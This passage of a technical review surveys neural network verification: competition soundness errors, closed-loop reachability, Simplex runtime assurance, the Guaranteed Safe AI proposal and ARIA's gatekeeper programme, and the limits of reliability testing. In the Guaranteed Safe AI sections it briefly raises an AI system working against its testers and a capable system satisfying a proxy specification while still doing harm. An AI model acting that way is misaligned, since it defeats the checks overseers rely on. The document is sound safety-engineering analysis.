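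NNV's 19 errors come from the CIFAR-100 image classifiers. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results must conflict on at least 19. NNV ranked first on this benchmark under the strict rule and last under the tolerance. Rounding may not be the cause, because one of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes its claims of proof as unsound.

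A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. Suppose an output has a maximum of 0.9999995 and a verifier proves that it stays below 1. With a tolerance of one millionth, the input that produces the maximum counts as a counterexample.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026, as Ladner and colleagues explain. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run that input through fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and can overturn another tool's claim to have proved the specification. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's claim.

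In a borderline case, the scoring rule can give one tool full points for a proof and another full points for a counterexample to the same specification. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes the judging reproducible but does not determine which tool is right. The reference program also rounds its calculations, so a different program or processor might put a borderline counterexample on the other side of the limit.

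### How many wrong answers remain

The 2026 results still contain many errors: 955 for the new tool Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 14 for SuperSimple. These figures count both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. Most of the errors by NeuralSAT and nnenum were on the small text classifiers, which both tools had handled without error in 2025.

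α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer among more than 3,100, again on SoundnessBench. This is a very low rate, but the true number could be higher. The organisers don't know the right answer to most instances, so a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They plan to explore using known answers where these exist. Besides SoundnessBench, the competition has a set of 3-SAT puzzles written as networks, whose answers its designer knows in advance. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors were on these puzzles.

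### Verifying the code itself

One way to avoid this difference is to verify the deployed program instead of the mathematical network. Software verifiers analyse C code and follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic. If such a tool were given the code for SoftSign and the claim that its output never decreases as its input increases, it should return the two inputs near 15 as a counterexample.

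Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs. These range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each comes with a property that the researchers already knew to be true or false, because they had either tried every input or built the program so that the answer was certain.

On average, the verifiers answered correctly for 11% of the programs and incorrectly for 3%, and gave no verdict for the rest. About one verdict in five was therefore wrong, far too many for a safety argument. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

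Software verification is difficult partly because C programs call library functions such as tanh, whose exact results depend on the library. The researchers supplied the source code of two such libraries, but the verdicts hardly improved. Size is another obstacle. An earlier study they cite found that software verifiers couldn't prove two ways of multiplying matrices equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10, while an ACAS Xu network has layers of 50 nodes.

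Most tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the first version of the benchmark came out. The second version has had a more moderate effect since late 2025. The benchmark is now part of the main annual competition for software verifiers, which gives developers a reason to improve their tools' results on it.

### Integers, fixed orders and margins

Another option is to make the program easier to analyse by quantising the network, which replaces floating-point numbers with small integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the total overflows. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 products without overflowing. Rounding occurs only when the program scales the total back to 8 bits.

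The fixed-point numbers that Pearce and colleagues used have the same advantage. Suppose the smallest step is 1/256. If a node adds 50 products exactly and then rounds once to the nearest step, the error is at most 1/512, about 0.002. If it rounds each product first, the error can reach about 0.1. A verifier can add either figure to its bounds, whatever order the device adds the products in. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get proofs that hold for the device.

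Quantising a network changes its weights, so a proof about the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one. The verifier has to analyse the quantised network with its rounding steps included. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites one tool for this, QNNVerifier, which uses model checking, a technique from software verification.

If the device needs floating-point numbers, the engineer can fix the order of operations. Generated C code running on one core adds in a fixed order, provided the engineer doesn't let the compiler rearrange the sums differently in each build. The simple structure that makes a time bound possible therefore also helps keep the output consistent. The verifier still needs this order as input, and Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format most verifiers use for networks, doesn't contain enough detail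 about the implementation.

Textbook error analysis offers a way to cover every order at once. If a node adds $n$ products $w_i x_i$, the computed sum $\hat{s}$ and the exact sum $s$ satisfy, to a close approximation,

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le n\,u \sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, for 32-bit numbers. For 50 products whose sizes add up to 10, the error is at most 0.00003 in any order. Later layers can magnify it, so the verifier has to carry it through to the output and prove the specification with that much to spare.

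Huge weights that cancel each other out would make this error bound so large that the verifier would not certify the network, which is the correct result. But the formula covers only changes in the order of addition. Some libraries speed up convolution with the Winograd method or a Fourier transform, which multiply different numbers and so need their own error analysis.

### Proofs that a small program can check

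A verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but proving that no counterexample exists is harder. Some verifiers therefore output a proof that a much smaller program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe proofs that follow the verifier's division of the problem into cases. In the toy network, suppose the specification says that the output $y$ stays below 1.5 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. When $x$ is positive, the first node equals $x$ and the second is 0. A counterexample would have to satisfy

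$$y - x = 0, \qquad y \ge 1.5, \qquad x \le 1.$$

Subtracting the third condition from the second gives $y - x \ge 0.5$, which contradicts the first. The verifier records how to combine the conditions, and does the same for negative $x$. The checker repeats the two calculations and confirms that the two cases cover all inputs. It does not have to search for a proof, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

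Proofs for real networks can become extremely large. The verifier deduces many intermediate facts, such as that a certain ReLU is always off, and stores each one with its own proof. Many of these facts are unnecessary, so Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the facts it depends on and delete the rest. On average, their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, depending on the benchmark. The verifier itself took 7–20% longer.

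These savings are relative to an earlier version of the same approach. The proofs are about the mathematical network, so they protect against a faulty verifier but not against rounding errors on the device. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require a checkable proof for every specification a tool claims to have verified.

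## Proofs and safeguards for the whole control system

Each command from a controller changes the state that the controller responds to next. A network can therefore meet its specification on every pass and still steer a vehicle into an unsafe state over several seconds. Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with a model of the plant, which is the machine the network controls.

### Bounding the motion step by step

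In the simplest version, time advances in steps of length $\delta$. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \delta\,\bigl(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + e_t\bigr).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, such as positions and speeds, and $u(x_t)$ is the network's command. $F$ describes how the plant moves by itself, $B$ describes the effect of the command, and $e_t$ is a disturbance within fixed limits, such as a gust of wind. The reachable set contains every state the system can enter from a given set of starting states. An "avoid" specification requires that no reachable state be unsafe. A "reach" specification requires every run to reach a goal region in time.

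For most plants, computing the exact reachable set is impractical, so verifiers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. They use bound propagation to bound the commands the network can give over all the current states, and then bound the motion for all those states and commands. The resulting set becomes the set of current states for the next step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, calls the sequence of sets a forward reachable tube. If the tube doesn't overlap the unsafe states, the "avoid" specification holds. If it does, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states that the system can never enter.

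The tube can widen very quickly if the verifier bounds position and velocity separately. Suppose a cart starts within 1 m of a mark, and $x$ is its position relative to the mark in metres. The network commands a velocity of $-x$ metres per second, and each step lasts half a second. The new position is $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, so the cart halves its distance from the mark at every step. But the separate bounds include only the range of each number, −1 to 1, and not the fact that the cart always moves towards the mark. They therefore allow a new position up to 1.5 m away.

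| Steps | True largest distance | Bound from separate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 3 cm | 7.6 m |
| 10 | 1 mm | 57.7 m |

Boxes cause a second kind of error when the plant rotates the set of states. If it rotates a square set by 45 degrees in each step, and the verifier draws a new upright box around the result, every box is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, calls this the wrapping effect and reports that it often made errors grow rapidly when researchers simply joined a network analysis to a plant analysis.

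*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the step-by-step method concrete analysis and contrasts it with symbolic analysis, which carries formulas rather than plain ranges from one step to the next. For the cart, a symbolic verifier keeps the command as $-x$, combines it with the position and gets exactly $0.5x$. But the formulas have to cover the whole run, so the problem grows with every step.

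CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, starts with boxes and uses symbolic analysis only for the steps where the check fails. It can also split the set of states partway through a run. On two test problems, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting states into the same number of pieces.

A real plant keeps moving between commands, so many tools bound its whole path, often with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the error.

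### The 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH, a workshop on verifying control systems, holds a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify plants with neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues published the latest results in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (July 2026). Four tools took part, all running on the same hardware. There were 12 benchmarks, some with several instances. In the table, "falsified" means the tool found a run that breaks the specification.

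| Tool | Instances listed | Verified | Falsified | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The totals can't be used to rank the tools because each team listed different instances. One of CORA's proofs covers only a reduced set of starting states. One immrax result, for a controller for a rotating body, is also in some doubt because the results table lists it as falsified and the accompanying text describes it as verified.

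The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, yet some of the proofs took a long time. In one benchmark, a network has to bring a quadrotor drone to a height of about 1 m and keep it there. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and needed 3,466 seconds, almost an hour. CORA, which uses a curved kind of zonotope, needed 33 seconds. JuliaReach couldn't prove the specification for the full set of starting states. It succeeded when the ranges of the six varying positions and speeds were each made 100 times narrower, which reduced the set to a trillionth of its original volume.

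CORA and JuliaReach both attempted the spacecraft docking benchmark, but no tool verified it on its full starting set. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach completed a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which sets a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting states probably add to the difficulty, because a spacecraft that starts at the nearest corner with the highest starting speed is already within 2% of the limit, and even a slightly loose bound is enough to make the proof fail.

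Long runs are also hard to verify. The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. CROWN-Reach did not resolve this benchmark, and CORA verified it only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume of starting states.

The training method can make closed-loop proofs much faster, as it does for image classifiers. The navigation benchmark has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states instead of single states. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

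Whether a system can be proved safe sometimes depends on how people are assumed to behave. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend. Its specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response, but CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed only two simplified patterns: the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, both tools proved the first pattern safe and found a near mid-air collision for the second.

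### When timing decides the verdict

In the single pendulum benchmark, a network must bring a tilted pendulum to within 1 radian of upright by 0.5 seconds and keep it there until 1 second. In the standard version, the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that this version meets the specification.

immrax can't model a command that stays fixed between readings. It assumes that the network responds continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails. A pendulum that starts at the largest permitted angle and speed is still outside the safe range after half a second. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already noted the disagreement a year earlier. A faster response made the outcome worse here, so an engineer can't assume that the continuous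 version is the safer one, or that a proof for one version covers the other.

The specification also fails in a third version, in which the plant too moves in steps, with a straight line replacing each curved stretch of motion. Akinwande and colleagues used this version for all their tests, following the competition's rules for discrete time. CLIPPER verified six of the eight specifications that hold in discrete time, more than any other tool they tried. No tool, including CORA, verified the other two, those for the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. A discrete-time proof does not cover what the real plant does between steps.

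The competition's equations treat the network as running instantly, so each command takes effect as soon as the network reads the state. On a real computer, the command arrives later. For a proof to cover the device, an engineer would have to find an upper bound on that delay and include it in the model.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance is a way to use a network that nobody can verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the subject, describes the usual form, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or even a human pilot, does the normal work. A monitor tracks the state of the plant, and when a safety violation is imminent, a switch transfers control to a backup controller. Only the monitor, switch and backup controller need proofs.

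The backup can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, performs a preset roll and pull-up and does not continue the mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in capability as fundamental to Simplex, because a simple manoeuvre is much easier to prove safe than a capable controller.

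A monitor of this kind catches bad commands. To catch late ones, engineers add a watchdog, a timer that the primary controller must keep resetting. If the network produces no command within a set time, such as 0.1 seconds, the watchdog starts the backup. The safety argument can then use that timeout instead of the network's WCET, which may be unknown. The watchdog, monitor and backup still need time bounds, and they must run where the network can't delay them. If they share memory or a power supply with the network, an overload that delays the network could also delay the backup.

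### When the monitor has to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set $R$ of recoverable states. Every state in $R$ is safe, and if the backup takes over in any of them, the system stays in $R$ from then on. A state can be safe without being recoverable. For example, a car driving towards a wall at motorway speed hasn't hit anything when it is 5 m away, but it can't stop in time.

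Let $h$ be the longest time that can pass between one check by the monitor and the moment the backup has control, if the next check fails. It includes the wait for the next check, the monitor's running time and the delay in the switch and the brakes. Let $\mathrm{Reach}(x,h)$ be all the states that the system can enter from $x$ within that time, whatever the primary controller commands. The monitor may leave the primary controller in charge only if

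$$\mathrm{Reach}(x, h) \subseteq R.$$

To see why, suppose the reachable set contains one state outside $R$. Nobody has proved anything about the primary controller, so it might bring the system to that state just as the backup takes over, and the backup might then be unable to prevent an accident. If the whole set lies in $R$, the system is safe at least until the next check. If that check passes, the same argument applies. If it fails, the backup takes over within $h$ from a recoverable state and keeps the system in $R$.

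Braking for a stationary obstacle is the simplest case. A car at speed $v$ that can brake at $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so a state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away. During the delay $h$ the car covers another $vh$ if its speed stays the same. The monitor therefore has to switch before the distance $d$ falls below

$$d = vh + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 m to stop. A delay of up to 0.3 seconds before braking adds up to 6 m, for a total of 39.3 m, and a delay of up to 0.6 seconds brings the total to 45.3 m. If the engineers set the threshold at 39.3 m and the switch then takes 0.6 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s (30 km/h). A high-water mark of 0.3 seconds therefore does not justify the shorter distance.

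Even these figures rest on an assumption that the condition above doesn't allow. They take the speed to be constant during the delay, but a faulty controller might accelerate. If the engine can add 3 m/s² in that time, the distances grow:

| Bound on the delay | Speed stays constant | Car may accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 39.3 m | 42.5 m |
| 0.6 s | 45.3 m | 52.1 m |

The braking rate is an assumption about the plant. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 72.7 m to stop, given the shorter delay and constant speed until braking begins.

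For more complicated plants, no such formula exists. A common shortcut, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink $R$ by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. Another option is to compute the reachable set while the system runs. The monitor then has to finish within a fixed computation budget, so the safety argument also depends on the worst-case running time of the reachability analysis.

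*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove in advance that the backup works. Before carrying out a command, the system checks a plan made up of that command and a sequence of backup commands meant to reach a safe state. If the plan passes, the system carries out the command and stores the rest of the plan. If it fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. But the system predicts the motion with a model of the plant, so an error in that model can still cause an accident.

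In a traditional Simplex system, the backup stays in control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for handing control back to the network and retrains the network after each unsafe command. Retraining would invalidate any earlier proof about the network, but the Simplex guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on the network.

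### Trials and weak points

Much of the evidence for runtime assurance of neural controllers comes from simulation. Mehmood and colleagues' system prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Phan and colleagues tested theirs on models of an artificial pancreas and a ground rover among obstacles.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested a related safeguard on real vehicles in its HACMS programme. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that formally verified components, such as the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. A Simplex system needs this kind of protection to keep its backup running when other software misbehaves. But HACMS tested security, so its results don't show whether a monitor switches in time.

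The monitor's reliability depends on the accuracy of its inputs. In the braking example, if the distance reading can be up to 5 m too high, the threshold has to rise from 39.3 to 44.3 m. This adjustment works for a radar with a known error limit. If the distance comes from a camera and a neural network, no verifier can currently prove an error limit for all real images. The network may also miss the obstacle altogether, in which case the monitor would never switch. A second sensor of a different kind makes this less likely, provided that the same fog or glare doesn't impair both.

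Some tasks have no safe backup. A car can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel creates a new danger. An aircraft can't stop, and a holding pattern is safe only while the fuel lasts. An artificial pancreas can withhold insulin for a while, but not indefinitely. In such cases $R$ may be empty under the strict definition, which requires safety for all future time. Designers then have to settle for safety over a limited period, after which a person or another system must take over.

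### The proposal for general AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general, including future ones more capable than people. They want proofs because testers can always miss a dangerous input, especially if an adversary or the AI system itself is working against them. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

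Closed-loop verification already has this structure on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can show that a program never produces a certain output, but not that its outputs never hurt anyone.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The options for the world model range from having none, through an opaque learned simulator, to a model with a proof that it faithfully simplifies the laws of physics. The options for verification range from ad hoc tests to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker results than a full proof, such as a sound upper limit on the probability of harm.

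#### Can anyone build the world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the world may be too complicated and chaotic to model accurately enough. One of their replies is that the guarantee can take the model's own uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof over $n$ steps still holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, this gives 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. A useful guarantee therefore needs a very small $\varepsilon$, and somebody has to justify it with evidence from outside the proof.

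Another reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable point about prediction, but the system needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses. To prove the system safe, a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose, using a model that people can inspect.

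Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions easier to get right.

People are especially hard to model, so the proposal is to describe a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and to prove safety for all of them. In VerticalCAS, the tools could prove safety when the model limited the pilot to the middle acceleration, but not with the least helpful choices, because the specification was then false. A model that allows for everything people might do could rule out most useful systems.

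Learned world models might cover situations that nobody can describe by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites work in which the gap between the learned model and the environment can be measured. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that good predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through the observations, the memory, the planning or later updates. Dalrymple and colleagues write that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, where measurements on old data are a poor guide to the error.

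#### Can anyone write the specification?

The specification for a docking spacecraft is one inequality, but a chatbot's might be "never give harmful advice", which is harder to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can replace harm with something easier to measure, but a capable system that optimises for the substitute may find ways to satisfy it and still do harm.

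Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need to define good behaviour, and that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. They also suggest starting with narrow properties, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The narrow examples are convincing and would be useful even if the larger plan failed, but they don't show how to specify safe behaviour for a general assistant.

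#### Can a verifier cope?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes a great deal of specialist work. Verification of neural controllers still has to scale much further, as the ARCH results cover networks of at most a thousand neurons and plants of up to 12 state variables.

One alternative to verifying a large network is to have an AI system write a conventional program for the task, with a proof that it is correct, and run that program instead. Runtime assurance also avoids the need to verify the large network, and Dalrymple and colleagues include runtime monitors and backup systems in their example of a self-driving car. Both options need a precise specification, and runtime assurance also needs a safe fallback, which a general assistant may not have.

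### What the British programme had delivered by 2026

The largest effort based on these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a layer that checks its outputs against a specification.

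By 2026 the programme had changed course. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the workflow. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who took over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

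The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA says the toolkit is still under development and reports no deployed AI system with the proposed kind of guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may yet produce one. One target Ammann describes is a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup, certified as a whole, which is the Simplex architecture again.

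### Whether AI makes proof cheaper

The work needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that. An AI system can search for a proof while a small, trusted program checks it, as with the checkable proofs that some neural network verifiers output. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

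The same division of labour can work for controllers. A certificate is a function whose existence implies that a system is safe. For the toy cart, $V(x) = x^2$ is one. Each step takes the cart from $x$ to $0.5x$, which cuts $V$ to a quarter of its value, so a cart that starts within 1 m of the mark stays within 1 m forever. Proving this takes two lines of algebra, whereas the tube had spread to almost 58 m after ten steps. For a complicated plant, nobody can guess such a function by hand, but a neural network can learn a candidate. A verifier then has to confirm that the candidate works at every state, which Ammann expects to take far less effort than finding it.

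Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that AI might make verified software "faster and cheaper" to produce, and Ammann calls the programme a set of bets. Neither gives figures for how much the cost has fallen. The case for cheaper verification is strongest for software, where the proof is about the code itself and the specification can often be exact. A proof about a physical system also needs a model of the plant, and engineers still have to measure brakes, sensors and delays.

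As proofs become easier to produce, trust in a system depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people check these for hidden gaps. Ammann also lists as an open problem how to show that a proof applies to the system actually in use. For example, an AI system could produce a flawless proof that a car which starts braking 39.3 m from an obstacle will stop in time if the delay is at most 0.3 seconds. A proof checker would accept the proof, but the car would crash if the real delay were 0.6 seconds.

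## What sampled testing can establish

Engineers have to test brakes and sensors no matter what they can prove about the code. Testing is also the main evidence about networks too large to verify. What testing can show depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble real use.

### The number of failure-free tests

Suppose a component fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the other tests. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, an engineer needs so many tests that a component no better than $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

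$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one test fails, 95% confidence requires about $4.7/p$ tests.

A timing test of 1,000 passes with no late ones therefore shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of passes are late. A controller that runs ten times a second could still be late once every 33 seconds on average. For the most critical functions, aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

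The calculation also assumes that the tests follow the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs that the component receives in use. If 2% of real landings take place in fog, about 2% of the tests should too. It also assumes that the tester notices every failure, which is easy when the software crashes but hard when it gives a subtly wrong answer.

### One failure in a billion hours

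In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so a test of one unit would take over a million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost rarely allows more than ten.

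Testing faster than real time helps only if the system handles inputs infrequently in normal use. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure drops to 16 days. At one input an hour, it is 32 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at this speed would save no time.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and a million simulated copies of a controller could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the simulator would have to produce every dangerous event that happens about once in a billion hours, at roughly its real frequency, and nobody has the data to check whether it does.

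Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't shorten the wait enough either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which testers removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

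The benefit of redundancy depends on the failures being independent, as with duplicate computers and late results. Suppose that two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that one in every 1,000 failures of the first coincides with a failure of the second. The programs then fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the target rate of once in a billion hours. To rule this out by experiment, an engineer would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which again takes billions of hours.

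In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on the same data seem at least as likely to share their mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another $s$ hours is

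$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda s}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A program that has run for ten years without failing has only an even chance of surviving the next ten. To show that the risk of failure in the next hour is as low as one in a billion, an observer needs a record of about a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered the good record of a developer's earlier products. That record is useful evidence only if the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has the evidence needed to show that it does.

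Software this reliable may exist, but testing can't demonstrate its reliability before it goes into service. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that science can justify "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies to sceptics that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

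The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was allowed to fail on one demand in 1,000, which takes about 4,600 failure-free tests to show with 99% confidence. The hardwired backup was allowed to fail on one in 10,000, which takes about 46,000 failure-free tests to show with the same confidence.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually have some evidence about a component before testing it, because they have reviewed the design and may have proved some of its properties. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, and few people could defend one in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements about the failure rate and uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

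Suppose an assessor is confident to degree $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is below a larger limit $b$. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and otherwise only just above $b$, where failures are hardest to catch. After $n$ tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the limit is

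$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Some protection systems are simple enough that they may contain no faults, so $\varepsilon$ can be 0. The table shows how much failure-free testing such a system needs for 95% confidence.

| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Limit of one failure in 10,000 demands | Limit of one failure in a billion hours |
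|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 tests | 336,000 years |
| 70% | 21,000 tests | 239,000 years |
| 90% | 7,500 tests | 85,000 years |
| 94% | 1,900 tests | 22,000 years |

Strong prior evidence can eliminate most of the testing for the nuclear system, but for the aircraft even the shortest of these tests would take longer than recorded history. An assessor who is already more than 95% confident before testing needs no tests, but the claim then rests entirely on the earlier evidence.

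Machine learning components also lack the advantage that they might be free of faults. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, assume that self-driving car software will always have some faults because it relies on machine learning for a complex task.

### When the tests may not be independent

A long run of successes can have a bad explanation. The tests may all be too easy, or the program that checks the answers may be broken. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include this possibility in the calculation. In their model, the component fails a test with probability $x$, and after one failure it fails the next test with probability $\lambda$. It passes $n$ tests in a row with probability

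$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = x$, the tests are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, every test has the same result as the first, so further tests add no information. A component with a failure probability of one in 10,000 then passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

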